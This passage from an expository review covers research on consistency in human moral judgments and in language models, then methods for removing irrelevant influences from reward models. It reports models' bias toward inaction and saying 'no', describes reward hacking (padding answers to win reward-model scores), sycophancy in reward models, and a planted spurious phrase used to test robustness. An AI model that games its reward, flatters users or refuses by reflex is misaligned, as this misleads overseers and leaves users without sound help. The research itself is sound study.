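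In the first experiment, 195 people judged a series of short stories and then rated their agreement with several statements, including this principle. One group read Transplant just before the ratings and the other never read it. The Transplant group agreed less with the principle, by 0.79 standard deviations among the 67 people who completed both parts of the study. About six hours later, the difference was still 0.59.

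In the second experiment, some people rated the principle only after the delay. Among them, those who had read Transplant still agreed with the principle less than those who had not. If you picked one person at random from each group, there was a 67% chance that the person who had not read Transplant gave the higher rating, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. Horne and colleagues conclude that people had revised the principle without anyone prompting them to think about it.

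About two-thirds of the participants in each experiment did not return for the second part, although they had given similar ratings to those who stayed. Nobody rated the principle before reading the stories, so the experiments compare different people and don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Horne and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may not have thought of killing an innocent person when they read "whatever means necessary". If so, Transplant may have changed how they understood the principle instead of leading them to give up a belief.

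Even if people did revise the principle, they may have revised the wrong judgment. A utilitarian would say they should have changed their verdict on Transplant instead. The experiments also don't show whether reading a case that supports the principle, such as Switch, would have made people agree with it more. If so, their view of the principle would have depended on which story they happened to read, which is a presentation effect. A learner should therefore show people cases on both sides before asking them to reconsider a principle.

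### Are people's moral trade-offs consistent?

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, looked for conflicts within a large set of similar judgments. They asked 1,745 Americans how a country that was certain to win a war should end it. Using only conventional weapons would lead to millions of soldiers dying, while bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner, saving more soldiers than the number of civilians killed. In most scenarios, respondents could also choose a compromise that killed some civilians and saved some of the soldiers.

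Each person judged 21 scenarios, which varied in how many soldiers were at risk and how many each civilian death would save. The researchers checked the answers against the generalized axiom of revealed preference, a standard of consistency from economics. Roughly, someone who chooses X when she could have had Y should not later choose Y when she could have had something better than X. For example, she would violate the axiom if she sacrificed a million civilians to save two million soldiers in one scenario, but refused to sacrifice the same number of civilians to save three million soldiers in another.

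A participant could commit up to 152 violations. Simulated people who answered at random had a median of 61. Other simulated people, whose answers varied with the scenario as the real participants' average answers did, had a median of 45. The real participants had a median of zero, and 71% of them committed no violations in the version where the soldiers were conscripts and the civilians had opposed the war. Most participants chose some compromises, so they did not avoid violations just by giving the same extreme answer every time.

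Guzmán and colleagues argue that people have an intuitive system that weighs moral values against each other. They see this as evidence against Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, because he and Fiery Cushman had suggested that the alarm people feel at harming someone can't be traded off against other values. Greene replied that his theory allows for compromises. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer that no version of the theory explains why the compromises were so consistent.

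The participants gave all these answers in about 15 minutes. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people about the same dilemmas twice, a week apart, slightly more than half reversed at least one verdict. People may weigh the same values differently on different days, even if they are consistent within one sitting.

Consistent answers can also be wrong. Neither someone who always spared every civilian nor someone who always sacrificed as many civilians as it took to save all the soldiers would commit any violations, but they can't both be right in every scenario.

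### When a conflict is only apparent

People's trade-offs changed when Guzmán and colleagues varied who had chosen to take part in the war. They estimated that the average participant gave civilians 0.61 of the moral weight, and soldiers the rest, when neither group was willing. The civilians' share was 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and 0.49 when the civilians supported the war. A learner that recorded only the numbers of deaths would classify these answers as contradictory, but consent is a plausible reason to treat the cases differently.

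Several philosophers argue that this happens often, because a feature can matter in one context and not in another. Shelly Kagan criticises the assumption that each feature of an act makes a fixed contribution, and that adding these up shows whether the act is right. Killing someone usually seems much worse than letting him die. But if he is trying to murder you, and you can stop him only by killing him or only by letting him die, either seems permissible. Kagan suggests that some features may work more like multipliers, so that self-defence reduces the importance of another feature to zero. Frances Kamm also argues that a feature's effect can change with context.

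Jonathan Dancy goes further and doubts that morality depends on general principles at all. If you borrow a book from a friend, that is normally a reason to return it to him. But Dancy thinks that if you discover he stole it from the library, you may have no reason to return it to him. On this view, someone who accepts a principle but rejects one of its implications may be mistaken only in stating the principle without exceptions.

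The woman's principle (a) seems to need an exception. Boxers suffer serious injuries for the entertainment of a crowd, but many people think boxing is permissible because the boxers agree to it. She could restrict the principle to suffering that the victims have not agreed to, but her approval of factory farming would still conflict with it, because the animals have not agreed to suffer.

A critic can test a proposed exception by applying it to another case. If the woman says that tradition excuses bullfighting, the critic can ask whether it also excuses dog fighting where that is traditional. If she says no, she has to explain what else distinguishes the two. If she can't, a learner should become less confident in her verdicts.

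### Is "better than" transitive?

Many charges of inconsistency depend on the assumption that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B, A is also better than anything worse than B. Guzmán and colleagues' test depends on it too. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels argue that this assumption is false.

Their examples have roughly the following form. A year of torture seems less bad than a pain that is 5% less intense but lasts twice as long. Each later pain in the series is again 5% less intense and twice as long as the one before. If each pain is worse than the one before and "worse than" is transitive, the last pain must be worse than the torture. After 100 steps, the pain is less than 1% as intense as the torture and lasts about 10³⁰ years. Yet many people think that the year of torture is worse than even an extremely long period of very mild pain.

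These judgments and transitivity form a conflict set. One can restore consistency by rejecting a comparison between neighbouring pains, accepting that the mild pain is worse than torture, or giving up transitivity, as Temkin and Rachels suggest. A learner that treated transitivity as a rule of logic would exclude the third option.

John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what comparative words mean. If so, someone who says that A is better than B, B is better than C and C is better than A has misused the word "better". Other defenders of transitivity try to explain the intuitions away. When two pains are almost equally intense, people may ignore the small difference and compare only how long they last, though small differences add up over many steps. People also can't imagine 10³⁰ years, so they may greatly underestimate how bad a mild pain lasting that long would be, just as the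 shoppers in Atlanta hardly distinguished 2,000 birds from 200,000.

These explanations are plausible, but they don't prove that "better than" is transitive. They give a learner a reason to trust transitivity more in ordinary comparisons, such as the war scenarios, than in comparisons of unimaginable lengths of time.

### Coherent and wrong

The woman could also become consistent by deciding that animals' suffering doesn't matter at all. She would replace principle a with a narrower one about humans and keep all her verdicts. If animals' suffering does matter, her views would then be consistent but mistaken.

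Richard Brandt objected that reflective equilibrium may be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". He saw no reason to assume that people's most confident beliefs are their most credible. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone whose considered judgments include the belief that random killing is morally required. If he is confident enough, he can reach an equilibrium that includes this belief.

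Defenders reply that wide equilibrium takes much more than making one's existing opinions consistent, since a person must also consider rival theories and the arguments against her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Kelly and McGrath's killer to a scientist so committed to creationism that he reaches absurd conclusions despite seeming to follow scientific procedure. T. M. Scanlon adds that we can accept that someone has searched carefully for reflective equilibrium without accepting that her conclusions are justified. This seems right, but it means that reaching equilibrium is not enough to show that a belief is correct.

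Peter Singer thinks that many considered judgments are emotional responses that evolved in circumstances that no longer exist. Defenders of reflective equilibrium say that a person can include this claim among her background theories, along with the results of experiments on how order and wording affect judgments. Singer replies that a method that can accommodate any criticism is close to vacuous. Scanlon partly agrees, but says that the method still rules out exempting a class of judgments from revision, or excluding one from consideration, before the process begins.

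How much coherence is worth depends on how reliable the judgments were to begin with. Suppose two people independently answer a yes-or-no moral question, that each has a probability *r* of being right, and that neither answer is more likely in advance. If they agree, the probability that they are right is

*r*² / (*r*² + (1 − *r*)²).

If each is right 60% of the time, their agreement raises the probability that they are right to 69%. That probability stays at 50% if each is right half the time, and falls to 31% if each is right only 40% of the time. The same calculation applies to two independent judgments by one person. If her judgments about animals are worse than chance, their agreement should make a learner less inclined to believe them.

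## Which human errors language models take over

A language model learns from human writing and verdicts, so it can pick up people's moral errors. It can also make errors that people don't, or avoid some that people make. For example, *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models tended more than people to see victims as morally good but were slightly less influenced by prestige.

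### How an error gets in

Developers first train a model to predict a huge amount of text. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) explain in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that models tend to reproduce the most frequent word patterns in that text. If charity appeals usually describe one child, a model may learn to follow such descriptions with generous responses.

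Developers then tune the model to answer questions, using example answers and preference labels. Each label records which of two answers a person thought was better. A reward model learns from these labels to score answers, and the developers tune the language model to produce answers that score highly.

This process can exaggerate a slight human bias. Suppose people choose a cautious answer over an equally good bold one 60% of the time. A standard reward model will score the cautious answer higher by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If the language model originally gave both answers equally often, tuning should in theory make the odds of the cautious answer exp(0.41/β), where β is the strength of a penalty for departing from the original model. With β = 1, the tuned model gives the cautious answer 60% of the time, as often as people choose it. With β = 0.1, the model gives that answer 98% of the time.

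Errors can also pass from models back to people. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT's inconsistent advice about trolley dilemmas changed people's judgments more than they realised. If those people later label answers, one model's error may end up in the next model's training data.

### Testing one model many times

Researchers can give models the same tests they give people. Unlike a person, a model doesn't get tired, and it normally begins each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so it can judge both versions of a case without the first affecting the second. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) checked 20 models for 30 biases with 30,000 new tests.

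A model can give different answers to the same question, so researchers have to measure this random variation before attributing a different answer to a change in wording. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) measured it using 2,939 personal dilemmas from an internet forum and nearly 30,000 altered versions. The four models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were most likely to change their verdicts on an altered dilemma when their answers to the original already varied. People's judgments about kidney patients were also least stable in the cases people disagreed about.

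A model's training data may also include descriptions of the experiment. The model could then repeat the published result, or the answer that psychologists recommend, without judging new cases the same way.

### Doing nothing and saying "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems in which self-interest conflicted with the good of a group. People often prefer doing nothing to acting, a tendency called omission bias. In the dilemmas, the models were even more likely than people to recommend doing nothing, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

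The models' preference for inaction was strong in the group problems. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

The models were also biased towards answering "no". Suppose your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on it. Omission bias can't explain this, because someone who preferred inaction would say "yes" to staying. 404 Media reports that on dilemmas from an internet forum, switching between the two wordings changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, compared with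 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested 13 models, some of them newer, on 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a friend is ready to put down a badly injured deer. The first version asks the model whether to tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless stopped, and the model is asked whether to stop them. A model that answers "no" to both questions recommends inaction each time, although the deer lives in the first case and dies in the second.

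Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, made the mistake of choosing inaction both times in 55% of pairs and the opposite mistake, intervening both times, in only 0.9%. A model that answered at random would make each mistake 25% of the time. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) chose inaction both times in 49% of pairs, compared with 11% for the version with 70 billion.

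These tests can't separate omission bias from a habit of saying "no", because "no" always means inaction. They also exaggerate how common the problem is, since Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when told to follow different moral theories. Five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, recommended inaction both times in an average of 17% of the selected pairs, but in only 7.5% of a random sample from the full set.

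Some models in this study had no overall preference for inaction. Grok 4.3 recommended inaction both times in 12% of the selected pairs and action both times in 15%. The figures for GPT-4o, which Cheung and colleagues also tested, were 6% and 9%. So their finding doesn't hold for every newer model, and even for the same model it may depend on the dilemmas and the wording.

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) found a similar change in the habit of saying "no". The study asked 16 models whether they agreed with statements such as "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store", about a man who can't afford surgery for his daughter. Four small models disagreed with each kind of statement about three-quarters of the time. If a model must agree or disagree, and doesn't regard the action as merely permissible, its rates of agreement with the two statements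 should add up to 100%. Across all 14 dilemmas, GPT-5.1's total was within 6 percentage points of 100%, and the totals for GLM-4.6 and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 were within 1.

These averages can hide large errors in opposite directions. In the robbery case, models from US companies agreed 40% of the time when the statement was that the man should rob the store, but disagreed 98% of the time when it was that he shouldn't. In the medical dilemmas, commercial models moved the other way. Part of this instability came from the format, which required a verdict before any reasoning. People who read 198 of the responses found that the reasoning contradicted the verdict in 13% of them.

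### Tracing a bias to a stage of training

Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find out where the models' biases came from. One had only been trained to predict text, another had been tuned as a chatbot, and the third, called Centaur, had been tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that only the chatbot version had strong omission and yes–no biases. Maier concluded that these biases came from tuning the model to behave as the company and its users wanted.

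*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested where models' cognitive biases come from by swapping the finetuning data between models with different patterns of bias. The resulting biases depended more on pretraining than on the finetuning data.

These findings are compatible. Exchanging one set of tuning data for another shows what explains the differences between models. If all chatbot tuning data encourage models to say "no", the exchange won't reveal it, but comparing a tuned Llama model with an untuned one will. However, Cheung and colleagues made that comparison with only one family of models, and the biases they studied may have a different origin from those in the exchange experiment.

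Comparisons with untuned models can also mislead. In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) tested whether 16 models would give more of a hypothetical $5 to an identified victim than to victims described by statistics. The effect was 0.47 standard deviations in the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 1.38 in the tuned version, which Raiyan takes as evidence that tuning amplifies the bias. But the difference in dollars hardly changed, from $0.86 in the untuned model ($3.11 versus $2.25) to $0.99 in the tuned one ($5.00 versus $4.01). Most of the apparent amplification arose because the tuned model's answers varied less. The tuned model also gave identified victims the full $5, which may have hidden a larger effect.

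### Identified victims and large numbers

Across all 16 models, Raiyan found an average effect of 0.22 standard deviations, about twice the human average that Lee and Feeley found for single victims. But the direction of the effect varied between models. Kimi K2.5 gave $4.36 to identified victims and $3.18 to unidentified ones, while GPT-5.2 gave $3.27 to identified victims and $3.95 to unidentified ones. DeepSeek-R1 also gave less to identified victims. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 don't copy the human bias, but if the victims' needs are the same, GPT-5.2's preference for unidentified victims also needs a justification.

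Even models that share the human bias may not respond to corrections as people do. When Small and colleagues taught people about the identifiable victim effect, those people gave less to Rokia, the identified victim. The same lesson left the models' gifts to identified victims unchanged and reduced their gifts to unidentified victims by about $0.18, which made the bias worse. The models could describe the effect correctly 94.5% of the time, so they didn't lack information about it.

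Asking for careful reasoning doesn't reliably help either. In Raiyan's experiment, telling models to think step by step increased the effect from 0.15 to 0.41 standard deviations. Telling them to maximise welfare removed the effect, but that instruction supplies a moral theory, so a learner couldn't use it to test that theory. In Lee and colleagues' study, by contrast, step-by-step reasoning reduced the average rate of double inaction from 30% to 14%, but increased double intervention from 6% to 14%.

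Models can respond to numbers even less sensibly than people do. The shoppers in Atlanta largely ignored the number of birds, but the models in Raiyan's study gave less as the number of victims rose, from an average of $3.29 for one person to $2.38 for three million. When the victims were fully described, the models gave almost the same amount to one person ($3.60) as to a group of eight ($3.59). As in the human studies, these are gifts rather than moral judgments. Also, $5 may seem to achieve little for three million people.

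Models do better when choosing between saving more lives and saving fewer. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 whom a self-driving car should spare. The models, like people, generally favoured saving more lives, though their preferences tended to be more uncompromising than people's.

The way a case is shown can remove this sensitivity. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave models dilemmas as text or as images. With text, models such as Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4o-mini were more willing to sacrifice lives when doing so would save more. With images, the numbers made much less difference, and often almost none. The images added this error, since the same models could use the numbers when they read them as text.

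### Labels, order and irrelevant stories

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that a change as trivial as relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's moral choices. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld, because the way researchers had presented the options had affected the results. This is a reason to doubt detailed comparisons, including Takemoto's, between people and older models.

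Researchers now often present each pair of options in both orders and average the results. This stops the order from favouring one option, but it can hide a model's order bias. A model that always chooses the first option shown will choose each option half the time and appear to have no preference. Researchers should therefore also report how often the choice changes when the order is reversed.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested the effect of mood by adding short stories, about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell for example, to moral dilemmas. When a dilemma had a clear right answer, adding an unpleasant story made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 percentage points less likely to choose it. Most of that drop came from adding a story at all, since unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than neutral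 ones did in any model.

Mood seems to have mattered more when models judged other people's behaviour. Gemma 3 4B's probability of answering "wrong" was 53 points higher after unpleasant stories than after neutral ones. The evidence for such effects in people is doubtful. For this test, Shaw and colleagues put the stories in the system prompt, which normally contains instructions for the model. Gemma may have mistaken the story for guidance on how to answer, an error that has little to do with human moods.

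### Checking answers without knowing the right one

Most of these tests work without a list of correct moral verdicts. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr set out the general method for cases in which people can't easily tell whether a model is right. They look for a condition P on a set of questions and a condition Q on their answers, such that:

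if P(x₁, …, xₙ) holds, then Q(y₁, …, yₙ) must hold,

where x₁ to xₙ are the questions and y₁ to yₙ are the true answers. If P holds for the questions but Q fails for the model's answers, at least one of those answers is wrong. In chess, for example, P might be that two positions are the same except that the colours and the player to move have been swapped. Q would then be that the positions are equally good for the player to move. Someone who can't evaluate either position can still catch a program that scores them differently.

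Even a crude check of a model's scores can find serious faults. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) trained a model to score how good situations were for people. The model gave "My cup is half full" 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" −1.7, but it scored winning $100,000 above winning $101,000. It also rated the death of everyone on Earth as better than being in a severe car accident. These mistakes are evidence that the check works, but they aren't evidence that today's models would fail it, because the 2020 model is far weaker than current ones.

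Comparing a model's answers across more versions of a case can show more about how often it is wrong. Suppose a model judges 100 equivalent versions of a case, and calls the act wrong in 70 and permissible in 30. At least 30 of its answers are mistaken, but the number could be 70 if the act is in fact permissible. A developer who made the model always give its majority answer would remove the inconsistency, but in that second situation all 100 answers would be mistaken.

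The rules of chess guarantee that P implies Q, but in ethics that inference needs a premise about which differences are morally relevant. It is easy to accept that the label "(A)" makes no moral difference, but a check that required the same verdict on near and distant victims would count Frances Kamm's considered view as an error. Even checks that look purely logical can depend on disputed assumptions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether models' judgments about which of two acts is worse are transitive, a requirement that Temkin and Rachels reject.

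### Stable and wrong

A model that condemned every act would pass any test that required the same verdict on equivalent cases. Elkins and Chun describe a soldier ordered to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. By their scoring, the small models endorsed firing 100% of the time, whether the statement was that he should fire or that he should not. Elkins and Chun say that these models ignored the word "not", but a model that ignored it would have been scored as reversing its position. The models were perfectly consistent by that scoring, but their consistency is not evidence about whether the soldier should fire.

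*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) therefore measures consistency and validity separately. It tests consistency by reversing the order of the options and checking whether models change their verdicts. Its validity tests include checking whether models side with a user just because the user is telling the story, and whether they can identify the accepted moral of a fable. The paper found that training models to reward their own moral arguments made them "decisive but pliable". Unlike the consistency test, the validity tests require some view of what the right answer is.

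Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because models that learned from similar text and from raters with similar biases may share an error without contradicting themselves or each other. If they all gave animals' suffering too little weight in every case, for example, changing the order, labels or wording would not expose the error. A critic could expose it by showing that it conflicts with something else the models accept or rests on a false belief about what animals feel, but this would not work if the models were also mistaken about those things.

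## Training a model to ignore irrelevant influences on human labels

A developer who finds that a model responds to something irrelevant can try to remove that influence during training. Developers usually do this in the reward model, whose scores determine what a language model learns to produce. Most of this research is about ordinary chat answers, where the irrelevant influences are features such as length and formatting. The same methods could apply to a moral rating that depends on whether the victim has a name.

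### What a reward model learns from labels

Developers usually fit a reward model's scores, *r*, with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)).

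This calculation uses only the texts and the choices, not the raters' reasons. If raters choose accurate answers, and accurate answers tend to be longer, a reward model can improve its predictions by giving points for length, which is much easier to detect than accuracy. A language model tuned to get high scores may then learn to pad its answers, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

In that case the labels are sound, and the error is only in the reward model. But raters may also prefer long answers just because they are long, and then the labels contain the error. Other influences come from the language model that developers turn into a reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models and found that their values differed depending on the language model they were built from.

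These faults persist in high-quality reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five and found biases related to length, overconfidence, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the order of answers, as well as biases towards the styles of particular language models. A simple correction that needed few labelled examples reduced some of these biases but not others.

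### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D’Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, defined what it would mean for a model to ignore an attribute. Let X be a text and Z the attribute, and let X(*z*) be the text as it would have been if Z had had the value *z* and everything unaffected by Z had stayed the same. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to Z if

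*f*(X(*z*)) = *f*(X(*z*′)) for all values *z* and *z*′.

If Z is whether the victim has a name, an invariant model gives the named and unnamed versions of a case the same rating. Invariance applies the familiar principle of judging like cases alike to a difference that someone has already declared irrelevant.

Most datasets contain only one version of each text, so a developer can't directly check whether a model meets the definition. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for a condition that every invariant model must satisfy in ordinary data, and found that it depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

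With film reviews, the label comes first, because the reviewer likes or dislikes the film and then writes about it. Suppose reviewers liked 80% of dramas and 50% of comedies. A model that recovered every reviewer's opinion perfectly, whatever the genre, would still give dramas higher scores on average. Requiring equal scores for the two genres would make it worse. The correct requirement is that scores don't depend on genre among reviews with the same label:

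*f*(X) is independent of Z, given Y,

where Y is the label.

With a reward model, the text comes first, because a rater reads the answer and then judges it. Suppose long and short answers are equally good, but lenient raters happened to get most of the long ones. The short answers that received a good label mostly had to satisfy strict raters, so they will tend to be better than the long answers with the same label. An invariant model should score them higher, and requiring equal scores within each label would be a mistake. Here the correct requirement is that scores don't depend on length overall:

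*f*(X) is independent of Z.

If the connection between length and labels comes from how someone selected the data, the requirement within each label is the right one, provided that length has no effect of its own on the labels. In Veitch and colleagues' experiments, enforcing the wrong requirement backfired.

Even the right requirement is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. For example, a model could add a point to half of the texts when they become longer and subtract a point from the other half. Long and short texts might then have the same distribution of scores, even though every score depended on length.

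A developer can enforce either requirement by adding a penalty to the training loss. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) does this for reward models using the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two distributions. For example, the method sorts answers into bins by length and penalises the reward model when the distribution of scores differs between bins. This works well if the extra length is only padding. But if long answers are often better because they contain more useful information, the penalty also trains the reward model to give less weight to that information.

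### Rewrites that change too much

A more direct approach is to ask a language model to write the missing version of each text. The developer can then compare the scores of two answers that should differ in only one attribute. But language models often change other things too.

For example, in *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) took film reviews and added typing errors to those that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review, changing only the opening letter, from a vowel to a consonant or the reverse. One review full of errors scored −7.6. GPT-4o made it begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Anyone who compared these scores would wrongly conclude that beginning with a vowel had lowered the review's score by two points.

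They solve this by rewriting twice. When GPT-4o changed the review again so that it began with a vowel, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than the original and a rewrite, gives an effect of zero. Across all the reviews, the estimates from double rewrites stayed close to zero as the researchers added more errors, while those from single rewrites became increasingly wrong.

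The method works if the unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and affect the score by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. Correcting spelling seems to meet these conditions, but naming a victim may not. A language model that changes "a child" to "Amina" might also add details about her age, family or origin. It is unlikely to add such details when it removes a name, so they would appear only in the named version and rewriting twice would not cancel them out. A researcher can look for such additions by reading the rewrites, but Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective standard of a good rewrite.

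After the correction, the estimated effect of length in real reward models was much smaller than a simple comparison of long and short answers had suggested. Reber and colleagues think that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They also found that a reward model designed to be less biased than an earlier one, including about length, had improved less than it seemed to and may have started to penalise complexity.

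### Adding pairs with known answers

Rewrites can also serve as training data. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use them in a method called Crome, which works as follows:

1. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer to a particular question good, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites answers to make one of these attributes better or worse. The training data record the better version as the preferred one.
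3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question, so that neither answer is any use, and label each pair a tie.
4. They keep the artificial pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train a new reward model on these and the original data.

For ties, the training loss is

−½ [log σ(*d*) + log σ(−*d*)],

where *d* is the difference between the two scores. The loss is smallest when *d* is zero. If one of two answers about photosynthesis is longer and has more headings, and the question is now about income tax, the reward model has to learn that these features don't earn any points by themselves.

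Srivastava and colleagues tried paraphrasing an answer and labeling the two versions a tie. This was better than using no ties, but paraphrasing can change the content of an answer. If the paraphrase leaves out an important fact, the tie label teaches the reward model that the fact doesn't matter. Attaching existing answers to an unrelated question avoids this problem because it creates ties without rewriting the answers.

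On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score, Crome achieved 87.8% with a model built on Gemma 2 9B. A standard reward model achieved 81.2%, and RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, achieved 82.5%. The largest gain over RRM was on safety questions (from 74.7% to 87.1%). However, in the Bradley–Terry version of the same experiment, Crome scored lower than RRM on difficult chat questions (65.8% compared with 69.2%).

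Srivastava and colleagues also used reWordBench, which changes the form of test questions and answers while preserving their meaning. Crome beat the other methods on most of the changes. But when a weaker language model made the artificial pairs, Crome's accuracy was only 67.9% on reWordBench, compared with 85.2% on RewardBench. A reward model unaffected by changes in form would have had almost the same accuracy on both.

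### Giving less weight to fragile labels

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use rewrites to decide how much the reward model should learn from each label. They define the margin of a pair as

*m* = *r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected).

They then make surface changes to the chosen answer, such as removing formatting or stock phrases, and calculate the margin again. A pair is sensitive if the margin changes a lot, or if it becomes negative, which means that the reward model now gives the rejected answer the higher score. The sensitivity of a pair, *s*, is

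*s* = average change in margin + μ × share of rewrites that reverse the preference,

where μ sets the importance of reversals. The weight of the pair in training is 1 − *s*, with a minimum of 0.1.

Suppose a pair has a margin of 0.6, and two rewrites give margins of 0.4 and −0.1. The margin changes by 0.2 and 0.7, an average of 0.45, and one of the two rewrites reverses the preference. If μ is 0.5, then *s* is 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, so the pair has a weight of 0.30.

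Liu and colleagues tested the method on RM-Bench, whose hard questions pair a good but plain answer with a worse one in a more elaborate style. Accuracy on these questions rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model built on Qwen3-4B, and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one built on Qwen3-8B. These gains are substantial, but random guessing would score 50%, so the smaller model only reached chance level. Gains on other tests were smaller. For example, the larger model's overall score on RewardBench 2 rose from 67.9% to 68.0%.

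The weights have to change as the reward model learns. When Liu and colleagues calculated them once, before training, accuracy on the hard questions fell to 38.5%, worse than with no weights. At that stage, the reward model has not learned which shortcuts to rely on, so the weights penalise the wrong pairs.

They made their changes with fixed rules rather than a language model, and checked that numbers in mathematics and code stayed the same. They acknowledge that a change may still sometimes remove useful information. The method would then give the pair less weight because the reward model had correctly responded to the loss.

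### Separating factors inside the model

The methods so far require someone to decide which changes to make to a text. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method intended to avoid this. An ordinary reward model converts a question and answer into a long list of numbers and calculates a score from all of them. CausalRM divides this information into "causal" factors, which it uses to calculate the score, and "non-causal" factors, which it doesn't.

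A second predictor tries to work out people's choices from the non-causal factors alone. The training process improves this predictor while changing the division of information to make it fail, so that anything useful for predicting choices moves into the causal factors. In simplified form, the reward model minimises

L_pref + λ₁ L_rec − λ₂ L_adv + penalties for carrying too much information.

L_pref is the usual preference loss, and L_adv is the second predictor's loss. L_rec measures how badly the two sets of factors together reproduce the original list, and including it prevents the model from throwing information away. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weight of each part.

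On conversations similar to its training data, CausalRM predicted people's choices 72.3% of the time, compared with 71.1% for the best of three other reward models. On less similar conversations, it achieved 62.3%, compared with 60.7%. Its scores for mathematical answers hardly varied with length, whereas the other reward models gave longer answers noticeably lower scores. (People often assume that length bias favours long answers, but in mathematics it can go the other way.)

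The differences were larger after Yang and colleagues tuned a language model to get high scores for mathematics. Tuning with CausalRM raised the language model's accuracy from 66.9% to 74.0%. Tuning with InfoRM, a related reward model that filters information without separating it into two sets, raised the language model's scores but lowered its accuracy to 48.0%.

Yang and colleagues also planted an irrelevant clue in the training data. They put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they put it before 30% of both. Training on the altered data instead of the original lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7 points.

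This is a good result, but the method doesn't guarantee it. CausalRM's only standard of relevance is whether a factor helps to predict the labels, and the phrase did help to predict people's choices in the training data. This standard is reasonable when raters respond to quality and length merely correlates with it, but it fails when the raters themselves respond to something irrelevant. If people consistently judge harm to a named victim more severely, the name helps to predict their ratings, so CausalRM would probably treat it as a causal factor.

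### Explaining a reward model's scores

Developers may also want to know what their reward model responds to before they try to correct it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer higher than another. It might propose that the reward model favours confident wording. The researchers test each explanation by adding the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the lower score should go up and the higher score should go down. They then train the explainer to produce more explanations that pass both tests.

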